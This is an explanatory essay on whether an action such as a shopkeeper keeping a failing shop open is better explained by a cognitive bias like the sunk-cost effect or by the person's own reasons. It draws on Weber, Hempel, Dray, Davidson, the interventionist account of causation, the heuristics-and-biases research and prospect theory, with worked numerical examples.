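# Bias or meaning: two ways of explaining what people do

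## What are the two ways of explaining what someone does?

People explain what someone does in two broad ways. They may cite a general human tendency, such as a mental habit that psychologists have found in experiments, and claim that it influenced the person in this case. Or they may describe the situation as the person saw it, so that the action makes sense from that point of view. Psychologists and behavioural economists (who study how real choices differ from those of an ideally rational chooser) mostly cite general tendencies, while historians and anthropologists mostly reconstruct points of view. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether the two ways compete.

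An invented case shows the difference. Maria owns a hardware shop that her father started. It has lost money every month for two years, and she has no particular reason to expect business to improve. Just before the losses began, she spent most of her savings on new shelving and a new shopfront, and she cannot get that money back. Her friends expect her to close the shop, but she keeps it open.

A friend of Maria's who has read some psychology puts this down to the savings she has spent. Economists call that money a sunk cost because it is gone whatever she does next. The sunk-cost bias is the habit of giving weight to such costs anyway. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) uses an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which two friends have tickets to a football game and a blizzard starts. The one who won his ticket stays at home, but the one who paid for hers insists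 on going so as not to waste the money. Maria's friend thinks she is likewise letting money she has already spent influence her decision.

Maria's sister explains it differently. When their father handed over the shop, he asked Maria to keep it going, and she promised. He has since died. Maria sees closing the shop as breaking her word to him, so she accepts the monthly loss.

The friend has given a bias explanation and the sister a meaning-based one. Either could satisfy a listener who had not heard the other.

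### The terms

Behaviour is anything a person does, including Maria's sneeze in the dusty stockroom. An action is behaviour the person means something by, such as turning the sign on the door to "Open". The movement alone does not determine which action it is. In *Explanation in the Social Sciences*, the philosopher Merrilee Salmon gives the example of one person cutting another with a knife. A description of how their bodies move is not enough to tell whether the cutting is surgery, assault, ritual or an accident. When Maria unlocks the door at eight, she may be opening for trade or letting in a valuer to price the stock for a sale.

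A construal is how a person understands the situation they are in, including what they think others are asking or doing. Maria thought her father was asking for a promise. Another daughter might have thought he was tired and hoping aloud that things would go well.

A reason is what a person took to count in favour of acting as they did, and Maria's reason is the promise. Philosophers also use the word for what actually favours an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing justifies the murder, but her supposed infidelity is still what moves him. Maria could be mistaken too. If her father told her brother, near the end, that she should feel free to sell, and the brother forgot to pass it on, the promise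 would no longer bind her, but it would still be her reason. A meaning-based explanation therefore has to show only that the action was sensible, or at least intelligible, given the person's construal and aims, even if the person was wrong.

A norm is a standard of correct judgement or choice. The norm in the sunk-cost case, which comes from economics, is that only future costs and benefits should count. A bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm. If Maria adds up a column of figures wrongly one evening, that is a mistake, and it becomes a bias when she and others in her position keep erring in the same direction. A bias explanation also treats the tendency behind such departures as a cause of the behaviour.

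A heuristic is a mental shortcut that answers a hard question by answering an easier one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman give the example of judging an object's distance by how sharply one sees it. This mostly works, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. Such predictable errors are called biases. For Maria, the hard question is whether the shop will ever cover its costs, which would take a forecast. An easier question is whether stopping now would waste what she has put in.

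A mechanism is the parts and steps by which a cause brings about its effect. Arkes and Blumer propose one for sunk costs. They start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost a lot hardly feels a little more loss, but finds the chance of winning some back very attractive. Arkes and Blumer also suggest that people find it hard to write the money off because stopping means admitting they wasted it. If this mechanism applies to Maria, she stays open because her savings are already gone, so another month's loss feels slight, and because closing would make the waste final.

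### What "she is biased" can mean

The friend who calls Maria biased could be making one or more of three claims: that her choice departs from a norm, that a general tendency produced it, and that she would have done the same without her own reasons. In conversation, people easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

Whether Maria's choice departs from the norm depends on which considerations one includes. Under the economists' rule, she should ignore her savings, but she need not ignore the promise, because breaking it would be a future consequence of closing. If she cares more about keeping her word than about the monthly loss, staying open satisfies the rule. The friend can call the choice a departure only by leaving out the promise, or by arguing that she gives it too much weight, which is a different complaint.

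Several writers also doubt that the rule condemns as much as the textbooks suggest. *Sunk Costs* (2004), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, reports an argument by the philosopher Thomas Kelly that the acts people usually describe as honouring sunk costs can be rational. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational but argues that a past investment is not yet sunk while the person can still change what it amounted to. The new shopfront might be an example, since Maria can still partly determine whether it was a folly or the start of a recovery. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, argues that people depend on being understood and trusted by others, so they reasonably want a plausible story about themselves in which their past choices were not blunders. Carrying on can protect that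 story. He adds that other considerations can outweigh this wish. They probably would for someone losing money every month, unless she had more than appearances at stake.

Experiments can test the claim about a general tendency. Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets for a university theatre at three randomly assigned prices: the normal $15, $2 off, or $7 off. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. In a questionnaire, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last tenth of a research budget on finishing an aeroplane even though a rival already had a better one. When no money had yet been spent on the project, only 10 of 60 said they would spend the same sum on it.

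Later work has made the sunk cost effect look weaker, at least outside questionnaires. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that a higher price may have led theatregoers to expect better plays, and so to attend more often regardless of the money spent. To rule this out, they ran an online experiment in which they told all 1,806 participants the range of prices in advance. Paying $2 more to enter a task of about fourteen minutes kept people at it for 1.1 minutes longer, a small effect of borderline statistical significance. They also varied how long YouTube viewers had to watch an advertisement, and found no overall effect on how long people engaged with the video. Most earlier field trials, on goods such as mosquito nets and water treatment, had found no effect either. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect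 in rational agents*, add that some reported cases in humans, mice and rats rest on a statistical error called attrition bias. Those who give up early drop out of the data, so the ones still waiting may be those who had most to gain from waiting in the first place. The friend can fairly say that people sometimes persist because of what they have already spent, but it is much less clear that the effect is strong enough to keep a shop open for two years.

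A tendency can also influence someone who breaks no norm. If a developer is about to build three hundred houses down the road, staying open may be the right choice, even if Maria knows nothing of the plan and stays only because she is thinking of her savings. Some philosophers would still call that tendency a bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, sets out two accounts of the word. On her own account, a bias is whatever steers a mind to one conclusion when the evidence fits several, for good or ill. The visual system, for instance, assumes that light comes from above, so we see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps and hollows. On Kelly's account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Both accounts have awkward cases. Johnson objects to Kelly's that someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" departs systematically from a norm without being biased. A critic of Kelly's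 book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a referee who always misapplies the same rule, equally against both teams, and seems merely incompetent. Kelly defends his view against Johnson's in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). Whichever account is right, showing that Maria departed from a norm is different from showing that a tendency influenced her.

The claim that Maria's reasons had no effect on what she did is the strongest, and neither of the others implies it. It is plausible in some cases. Johnson imagines an evaluator with sincere egalitarian views who turns down a woman's application to a mathematics programme because she "just seems" less suitable, on grounds that would not hold up under questioning. An association between women and being bad at mathematics explains most of that decision, and the evaluator's stated reasons explain little of it. Sunk costs are different,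 if Arkes and Blumer are right about the mechanism. A person who carries on because stopping would be a waste is acting on a reason, though perhaps a poor one. So if the friend proved that the sunk-cost tendency kept Maria's shop open, he would have shown that her reason was the savings and not, or not only, the promise. He would not have shown that she acted for no reason.

### Two requests, and when the answers conflict

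The friend and the sister disagree partly because they are asking different questions. The friend is asking why people who have put a lot into something tend to hang on to it, and the answer has to hold across many people, most of whom have made no promises to anyone. The sister is asking what Maria saw in staying open, and a truth about shopkeepers in general does not help much with that. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, students imagined that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Thirty-three chose the $100 trip and 28 chose the $50 trip. This is good evidence of a tendency, since by the economists' norm nobody should have chosen the $100 trip, but it does not show which group a given person belongs to.

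Jonathan Dancy, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, makes a similar point about reasons. In his view there is only one sort of reason, and people use that notion to answer the separate questions of what moved someone to act and what justifies the act.

The explanations do conflict when each is meant to identify what made the difference to Maria's choice. Doody's definition of honouring sunk costs gives a way to test them. A person honours sunk costs if she carries on but, with everything else the same, would have stopped had she not sunk them. Suppose an insurer had paid for the refit, but Maria had still made her promise. If she would still keep the shop open, her savings were not needed to keep her there. Then suppose she had spent the savings but promised nothing. If she would close the shop, the sister is right and the friend is wrong.

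Maria might instead close in both imagined cases, because neither the savings nor the promise would be enough alone to keep her open. Both explanations would then be true but incomplete. Or spending the savings might have changed how she saw her situation, leading her to remember a vague remark of her father's as a solemn request. The sister would then be right that Maria saw staying open as keeping a promise, and the friend would be right that the savings led her to see it that way.

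The test is hard to apply because it is not always clear what "everything else the same" requires. Doody himself asks whether, if wasting a paid-for ticket reliably makes someone feel guilty, we should keep the guilt fixed when we imagine that the ticket was free. Maria's case is harder. She may have paid for the shopfront to keep her promise, and then imagining away the expense also removes part of what she did for her father. Her father's decades in the shop are a past investment too. Researchers have begun to ask whether people persist because of what others have invested, as in the experiments reported in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*. A determined friend could therefore describe even Maria's loyalty as a response to her father's sunk costs.

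### Who takes which side

This disagreement is much older than the experiments. Salmon traces the causal side to John Stuart Mill, who held that thoughts and feelings cause actions and that these causes can be studied by the methods of physical science, though less exactly. In the twentieth century Carl Hempel argued that to explain an action is to derive it from the circumstances and a general law, such as one about what people disposed to act rationally do in situations of that type. Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky, and the behavioural economists who took up their work, rarely speak of laws, but they too look for general causes and test for them on groups. The other side includes interpretive social scientists, philosophers who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood. Collingwood thought that an action has an "inside", the thought it expresses,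 and that a historian who has found the thought has no separate cause left to look for. Peter Winch, who followed Wittgenstein, stressed shared rules. Killing an animal is a sacrifice only where people have a practice of sacrifice, and in the same way Maria can break a promise only where people have a practice of promising. Winch held that such rules give an action its meaning without causing it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described his own work as interpretation and doubted that covering laws had any part in it. Others have tried to combine the two approaches, including the sociologist Max Weber and the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is also a cause of the action.

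## Are a person's reasons causes of what they do?

Maria's sister says that Maria keeps the shop open because she promised their father she would. This could mean that the promise caused her to stay open, much as a hard frost makes a pipe burst. Or it could mean only that the promise shows the point of staying open, as the rules of chess show the point of moving a king out of check. If reasons are causes, the sister and Maria's friend have named rival causes of one decision, and evidence might show which of them is right. If reasons are something else, the friend could be right about what caused the decision without contradicting the sister.

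### Weber asks for both

In *Definition of Sociology*, from the posthumous *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber defines sociology as a science that interprets social action in order to explain its course and effects causally. Such an explanation must be adequate on the level of meaning, so that the parts of the conduct fit together in a way we recognise as typical. It must also be causally adequate, which means that experience gives some probability that people in such circumstances will act this way. In Weber's example of a sum, the rules of arithmetic make the correct answer intelligible, but only experience shows how often people get it right and which mistakes they typically make.

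Weber thought an interpretation could be perfectly clear and still wrong. People hide their motives from themselves, and two acts that look alike may have different motives. Someone may also feel several impulses at once, and then only the outcome shows which was stronger. So without evidence of what people do, an interpretation remains a plausible hypothesis. He also thought a regularity was not enough if nobody could make sense of it, however exact the figures. Gresham's law meets both requirements. When two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. Anyone can see why they would, and statistics confirm that the better coins disappear from circulation.

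The causal demand does not require a universal law. Turner (2005), in *The Continued Relevance of Weber's Philosophy of Social Science*, traces it to Johannes von Kries, Weber's colleague at Freiburg. For von Kries, an adequate cause is one that raises the probability of the outcome when added to a chosen set of background conditions. The sister would meet the demand if owners who had made such a promise kept failing shops open more often than similar owners who had not. Where nobody has such figures, Weber allowed an "imaginary experiment", in which one imagines the motive absent and works out what would then have happened. He called this dangerous and uncertain. Imagining that an insurer had paid for Maria's refit is one such experiment.

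Weber also allowed for something like a bias explanation. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, he would first work out what the traders would have done if they had stayed calm, then use emotion to explain the difference. Turner points out that psychologists of decision-making do much the same when they treat departures from a normative model as biases. Weber insisted that his method was only a convenience and implied nothing about how rational people usually are.

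### Bringing an act under a law, or showing its point

In a 1942 article on history, Hempel required that the event follow by strict deduction from well-confirmed laws and earlier conditions, not just be made more probable by them. Historians seldom mention laws. Hempel thought this was because the laws are too familiar to need stating or too hard to state precisely, so most historians offer only an "explanation sketch" for others to fill in. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held a similar view, used the partition of Poland in 1772 as an example. If we explain it by the combined strength of Russia, Prussia and Austria, we rely on the trivial law that when two armies are equally well armed and well led, a vastly larger one wins. Hempel allowed that a historian might get ideas by imagining himself in someone else's place, but the ideas would still need testing. A historian who could not imagine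 being paranoid might also explain a paranoid ruler's actions perfectly well from abnormal psychology.

The Canadian philosopher William Dray thought this missed what historians are looking for. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), he takes a case from G. M. Trevelyan's history of the English Revolution. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis was vexed with the English king, James II, who had just refused his help. He also calculated that William's landing would start a long civil war, which would let him do as he liked in Europe. There was no long civil war, and Trevelyan calls the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life.

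For Dray, explaining the withdrawal means reconstructing this calculation and seeing that, if things had been as Louis believed, withdrawing would have been the thing to do. Louis need not have recited the calculation to himself. The historian starts from what would make sense to anyone and adds the agent's own beliefs, aims and principles, each supported by evidence such as letters and dispatches, until the calculation matches the act, a point Dray calls a logical equilibrium. The historian is therefore relying on a principle of action, of the form "in such a situation, the thing to do is this". Such a principle can hold even if people often fail to act on it, because it concerns what there is reason to do, whereas a law is false if people often fail to do what it predicts.

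The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse. Trevelyan remarks elsewhere that it is no wonder King William, who had weak lungs, kept away from the London smoke when he could. Dray asks whether this means that anyone with weak lungs would have done the same, or that anyone sensible would, and the sentence allows both readings. He thinks historians usually want the second reading and fall back on the first only when they cannot find a rationale: "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must." On this view, we should try the sister's kind of explanation before the friend's.

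Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that a principle of action cannot explain why anyone acted. Knowing that it was rational for Louis to withdraw gives us no grounds for believing that he did. For that, we also need to know that Louis was a rational agent, meaning that he was disposed to do what was rational, and that any rational agent in his situation would withdraw. Hempel argued that this last statement is a general law because it describes how such agents behave.

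Louis's vexation with James shows that the objection is a good one. Louis could have gone through the calculation, found it sound, and then withdrawn his troops purely out of pique. Withdrawing would still have been the thing to do from his standpoint, and Dray's reconstruction would be accurate in every detail, but it would not explain why Louis withdrew. Hempel's own version has the same problem. On that version, Louis was in the situation, he was generally rational, rational agents in that situation withdraw, and he withdrew. All of this can be true even if he withdrew out of pique, because a man who usually acts on sound calculations may not have acted on this one.

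It is also doubtful that the laws exist. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), considers candidates such as "people act from self-interest", "people follow their religion" and "people decide by rules of thumb". Each is true of only some people some of the time. Little recommends looking for mechanisms instead. Hempel's demand for laws is easier to meet because he accepted statistical ones, but a law about what rational agents probably do leaves open whether Louis was an exception.

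Hempel himself raised a deeper difficulty. We cannot use someone's behaviour to test what they want without assuming something about their beliefs, or to test what they believe without assuming something about their wants. Either way, we seem to assume that they act rationally on both. On that assumption, if Henry goes out into slush without galoshes, we may conclude that he did not know about the slush or does not mind wet feet, but never that he was irrational. Hempel thought that we should sometimes give up the assumption of rationality instead. A person may overlook something they know, forget part of what they want, or reason badly, especially when tired or in a hurry. He suggested treating the rational agent as a model, like the physicist's ideal gas. Real cases approximate the model, and further laws might explain how they depart from it. A bias explanation could supply some of those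 laws, provided that we have independent evidence of what Henry believed and wanted.

### The case against causes

By the early 1960s, many English-speaking philosophers denied that reasons were causes, a view Davidson later overturned (Candlish and Damnjanovic, *Reasons, actions, and the will*). They held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

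Much of the inspiration came from Wittgenstein, and one of the most influential works was *Intention* (1957) by his student Elizabeth Anscombe. She observed that an act is intentional only under some descriptions. If a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, his act is intentional as sawing a plank but not as sawing Smith's plank. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If you ask why I knocked a cup off the table and I answer that a face at the window made me jump, I have named a cause, and you will conclude that I did not do it on purpose. If I answer that I wanted to frighten the cat, I have given a reason. She allowed that the two can shade into each other. But a cause has its effect however we describe it, while a reason supports an act only under certain descriptions, which led many readers to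 conclude that reasons could not be causes.

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch argued that someone follows a rule only if they could get it wrong and others could in principle recognise the mistake. A falling stone behaves regularly but cannot make a mistake, so regular behaviour is not the same as following a rule. An observer who has recorded the regularity has therefore not yet understood what people are doing. Winch used this against Weber's demand for statistics. Someone might learn how likely each Chinese word is to follow another and still understand no Chinese. Statistics may make us suspect that an interpretation is wrong, he argued, but they cannot settle what the act meant, and a wrong interpretation has to be replaced by a better one.

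Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), argued that social scientists have no data free of interpretation to start from. We make sense of an action by finding how it coheres with what the situation means to the person. The action need not be rational, since a person's view of their situation can be confused, and then we have to describe the confusion. If someone rejects our reading, we can only offer them readings of other things the person did or said. Some meanings also belong to a whole society. Where people have no idea of independent parties bargaining for advantage, nobody can be bargaining, even if an outsider's questionnaire records that they are.

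Winch and Taylor give good grounds for thinking that studying the causes of an action requires interpretation, at least to say what the action is. But neither shows that reasons have no effects. A chess rule determines which moves are mistakes, and a player's knowledge of that rule can still be among the causes of her moving the bishop diagonally.

The logical connection argument was supposed to rule that out. A. I. Melden gave a well-known version in *Free Action* (1961), and Winch and others used the same idea. Set out in steps, it runs:

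1. A cause and its effect are distinct, so we must be able to identify each without mentioning the other, and only experience can teach us that they go together.
2. We cannot identify a desire to turn on the light without mentioning turning on the light.
3. The desire and the act are therefore connected in meaning, and we do not need experience to connect them.
4. So the desire does not cause the act.

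Davidson (2001) rejected the first step of this argument in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection that opens with his 1963 paper on reasons and causes. Cause and effect have to be distinct events, but we can still describe one in terms of the other. If a burst pipe caused a flood, we can call the burst "the cause of the flood". The sentence "the cause of the flood caused the flood" is then true by its meaning alone, yet the burst still caused the flood. Causation holds between the events themselves, so a connection in meaning between their descriptions does not rule it out.

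The link in meaning between a desire and an act is also looser than the argument requires, since people often want to turn on a light and do not do it. Davidson compares desire with solubility. Saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble is not very informative, but it rules out other explanations, such as that something else in the water ate it away. Desires explain more than solubility does, because they also show in feelings and other actions. The part of the argument that survives is that a reason must fit the act in content, and Davidson built this into his own account.

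### What "because" adds

Davidson calls the reason for which someone acts a primary reason. It consists of an attitude in favour of actions of some kind, which may be anything from a lifelong principle to a passing whim, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. His primary reason explains it when we describe it as turning on the light, but not when we describe it as alerting the prowler. Davidson therefore accepts Anscombe's point about descriptions but denies that it shows reasons are not causes.

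He then raises a difficulty for the view that a reason explains an act simply by fitting it. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Maria has two reasons for staying open, her promise and her wish not to waste her savings, and acts on only one. Both make staying open intelligible, so that cannot be what makes one of them the reason she acted on. Something must make it true that she stayed open *because* of the promise, and Davidson proposes that her attitude to the promise and her belief about it caused her to stay open. This was also missing from Louis's case, on both Dray's account and Hempel's.

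Davidson admits that his argument depends on there being no better account of how reasons explain actions. He asks those who believe in a different pattern of explanation to identify it. He says that placing an act in a wider context is not enough, because the context contains both the reason and the act without explaining how they are related. He also thinks that people can be wrong about which reason moved them. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which wish made them do it.

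Davidson's view allows for acting against one's better judgement. He argues that the reason with the strongest causal influence need not be the one the person thinks best. Maria could sincerely believe that the promise matters more than the money and still stay open because of the money. If reasons only showed the point of an act, it would be hard even to describe this case.

If reasons are causes, Hempel's demand for laws seems to return, and Davidson agreed that every cause falls under some law. But the law need not be stated in the words we use to describe the cause. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. No law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, and probably none connects hurricanes with catastrophes. The law that applies will be stated in the terms of physics. In the same way,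 Davidson held, each reason is also a physical event, and a strict law covers it under its physical description. He thought there could be no strict laws about beliefs and desires as such, partly because we can attribute them to a person only by finding that person largely rational, and physics has no such requirement.

Critics, notably Jaegwon Kim, objected that if an event causes others only because of its physical properties, the fact that it is also Maria's memory of a promise seems to make no difference to what it causes. Davidson would then have shown that her reason is a cause, but not that it causes anything because it is a reason.

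### Causes that work the wrong way

Davidson himself found a different problem. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and he loses his grip. His desire and belief fit what happened and caused it, but he did not let go on purpose. The causal chain is deviant, meaning that it runs from the reason to the movement by the wrong route.

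Some deviant chains go wrong outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the person's plan, which may rule out the pig case. It does not help with the climber, because there the chain goes wrong between his thought and the movement of his hands. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the reasons for it, but he continued to believe that they do cause it.

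Later defenders of the view that reasons are causes have tried to handle such cases. John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), required that the movement be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that someone who had intended a slightly different movement would have made that one instead. The climber's trembling was not sensitive in this way. Philosophers still argue over whether such conditions cover every case. The climber example does not refute the claim that reasons are causes, but it does show that being someone's reason takes more than being a cause.

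### Answers without causes

Some philosophers have tried to meet Davidson's challenge by explaining "because" in other terms. In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson starts from the way we explain one thing we are doing by a larger thing we are doing. "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette" places the egg-breaking inside an action already under way, without mentioning a desire or an earlier event. This account fits Maria's case rather well, since she might say that she is opening up this morning because she is keeping her word. But if she is also trying to recover her savings, we still need to know what makes this morning's opening part of one project and not the other.

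Pamela Hieronymi, in *Reasons for Action* (2011), argues that Davidson's answer leaves out the agent's own reasons. Maria's reason is the promise, which is a different sort of thing from a belief or desire. On Hieronymi's account, a person acts for a reason when they take certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby form an intention, and carry it out. This distinguishes the two Louis XIVs, because only one of them settled the question on the basis of his calculation. Someone who thinks reasons are causes can reply that settling a question and carrying out an intention look like causal processes too.

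Scott Sehon addresses the challenge most directly in *Teleological Realism* (2005). He argues that an explanation by reasons names the goal at which a person directed their behaviour, and that we find the goal by asking how the behaviour would have changed in different circumstances. If Maria would have sold the shop to a buyer who agreed to keep her father's name over the door, that is evidence about what she was aiming at. Sehon denies that this makes the goal a cause. Yet his evidence, a pattern of what would have happened under other conditions, is very close to what some recent philosophers mean by causation.

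### Causes as things one could change

Many in the older debate assumed, with Hume, that causes must fall under laws. On the interventionist account, which James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), something is a cause if changing it would change the effect in at least some circumstances. The change must come from outside, override whatever normally controls the supposed cause, and reach the effect only through that cause. Barometers fall before storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the falling barometer does not cause the storm.

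Suppose Maria's brother finally remembers their father's message that she should feel free to sell the shop. If she believes him and sells it, and the message affected her only by releasing her from the promise, then the promise was among the causes of her keeping it open. That last condition is hard to meet, because the news might also upset her or give her an excuse her friends will accept. The theatre-ticket experiment had the same weakness, since the price may also have affected people's expectations.

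This account settles several of the disputes. The relation between a reason and an act has to hold only across some range of changes, so strict laws of psychology aren't needed. A reason can be linked in meaning to an act and still cause it, as long as a person can have the reason and fail to act. The account also offers an answer to Kim. If changing what Maria believes about the promise would change what she does, then the content of her belief makes a difference, whatever is going on in her neurons. Kim's followers reply that her neurons also change when her belief does, and that they may be the only cause of what she does.

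Single cases remain difficult. Suppose that Louis withdrew out of annoyance, but would have withdrawn because of his calculation if he had not been annoyed. By a simple test, the annoyance made no difference, because he would have withdrawn without it. Woodward's fuller definition deals with this by removing the annoyance while holding fixed that the calculation played no part. But a historian would still be trying to find out whether the calculation played a part.

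An interpretivist who accepts all this can still doubt, following Taylor, that anyone can change a single construal and leave the rest of a person's outlook alone. If Maria comes to believe that her father never asked for a promise, she may also see his last years and her own reasons for spending the money differently. An interpretivist may also follow Winch in holding that shared practices are not causes in this sense, because without the practice of promising there would be no promise. An interventionist can grant this and still hold that learning the practice as a child was one of the causes of what Maria did later.

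The climber is the interpretivist's strongest example. If he had not wanted to be rid of the weight, he would have kept his grip, so by the interventionist test his desire caused him to let go. The same is true of a climber who lets go on purpose. We might be able to distinguish the two men with more manipulations, since the one acting on purpose would have reached for his knife if the rope had jammed. But nobody would think to test that without already having some idea of what he might be trying to do.

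## When does a bias explain behaviour, and when does it only name it?

On the interventionist account, Maria's friend and her sister both need evidence that changing the cause each proposes would change what Maria does. If the friend's only evidence of sunk-cost bias is her decision about the shop, he has merely redescribed that decision in more technical words.

### From an error to a heuristic

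Tversky and Kahneman had a method for going beyond naming a bias. Their research programme, known as heuristics and biases, studies systematic errors to find out how people reach judgements in general, including good ones. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) compares this with the way errors in judging distance reveal which cues the eye relies on. The investigator shows that people depart from a norm in a consistent direction, proposes a heuristic that would produce the departure, and then uses that heuristic to predict something beyond the departure itself.

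One of their main heuristics is representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it fits a type. In an early experiment, participants read short descriptions of people. Some were told that the descriptions were drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants then estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. The norm is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a description with the make-up of the group, or base rate. Under this rule, the odds that a given description belongs to an engineer should be more than five times as high with 70 engineers in the group as with 30. If people told there were 30 engineers put the chance at 50%, people told there were 70 should put it at about 84%, but the actual difference between the two groups' estimates was small.

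Psychologists call this departure base-rate neglect, but the name doesn't explain why it happens. Participants might have overlooked the numbers or misunderstood them. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that participants were asking themselves how much each person resembled an engineer, and resemblance does not depend on how many engineers there are. If so, people who rank occupations by how likely someone is to hold them should produce nearly the same order as people who rank them by how well that person fits the stereotype of each.

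To test this, they gave one group of participants a personality sketch and asked them to rank occupations or fields of study by how closely the person resembled people in each. Another group ranked the same list by how likely the person was to belong to each. A third group saw no sketch and ranked the list by how common each item was. The resemblance and probability rankings were almost identical, even when the experimenters had warned participants that such sketches were poor guides. When participants had no sketch, they based their predictions on how common each occupation was, so they knew the base rates but stopped using them once they had a description.

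The two rankings could have differed, so their agreement is evidence for the heuristic and not just for the error. But participants may have taken "probable" to mean something like "fitting". The same doubt applies to the Linda problem, in which most people rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" for a woman who sounds like a feminist.

### Prospect theory in numbers

Representativeness predicts only the direction in which judgements will lean. Prospect theory, which Arkes and Blumer borrowed to explain sunk costs, predicts amounts as well, in choices between gambles. The norm in this case is expected utility theory, on which a person values each possible outcome by the wealth it would leave them with and weights it by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, change both parts. In their theory, people value outcomes as gains or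 losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and weight them by a distorted version of the probability. The value v of an amount x, and the weight w of a probability p, are:

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar count for a little less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain, which economists call loss aversion. The function w overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums.

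Suppose someone offers Maria a coin toss in which she wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails. On average the toss is worth $25 to her. The formulae give a different answer:

1. The value of winning $150 is 82.2, and the value of losing $100 is −129.5.
2. The weight of an even chance is 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss.
3. The gain therefore contributes 34.6 and the loss −58.8.
4. The total is −24.2, which is worse than the zero she gets by declining, so she declines.

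The same formulae predict that she would accept only if the prize reached about $274. The median student in the experiment wanted $202. The theory correctly predicts that people demand much more than $100, but its figure is more than a third too high for the same students who supplied its numbers. One likely reason is that each number is a separate median, so together they may not describe any one student. The formulae are more accurate for gambles without losses. They price an even chance of winning $100 at $37, and the median student priced it at $36.

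The theory also implies four attitudes to risk. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely. When the probabilities are small they do the opposite, buying lottery tickets for unlikely gains and insurance against unlikely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. With a few numbers, the theory covers a large range of choices and rules out many others, which a label such as "risk-averse" alone could not do.

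In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and an international team (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Much of the original argument rested on contrasts between pairs of questions, in which people's answers to the two were inconsistent under expected utility theory. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated in the combined data, and at least 77% replicated in every country, but most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reversal of preferences when gains become losses. In the contrast that failed, people were evenly split on both questions, so as a group they had no preference to reverse.

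Prospect theory fitted 91% of the choices, but this figure overstates its success, because any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. Only 47% of the choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory. Culture may also matter. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, concluded that culture has more influence on choices between options described to people than on choices between options they learn about from experience.

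These results show that the pattern was not limited to the students and academics who took part in the 1970s. But Ruggeri's team repeated the original questions, and a theory that fits those may not predict the answers to new ones. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) cites a review by economists of fifty years of evidence on utility curves, including prospect theory's value function. The review found that curves fitted to some of the data predicted the rest little or no better than naive alternatives did.

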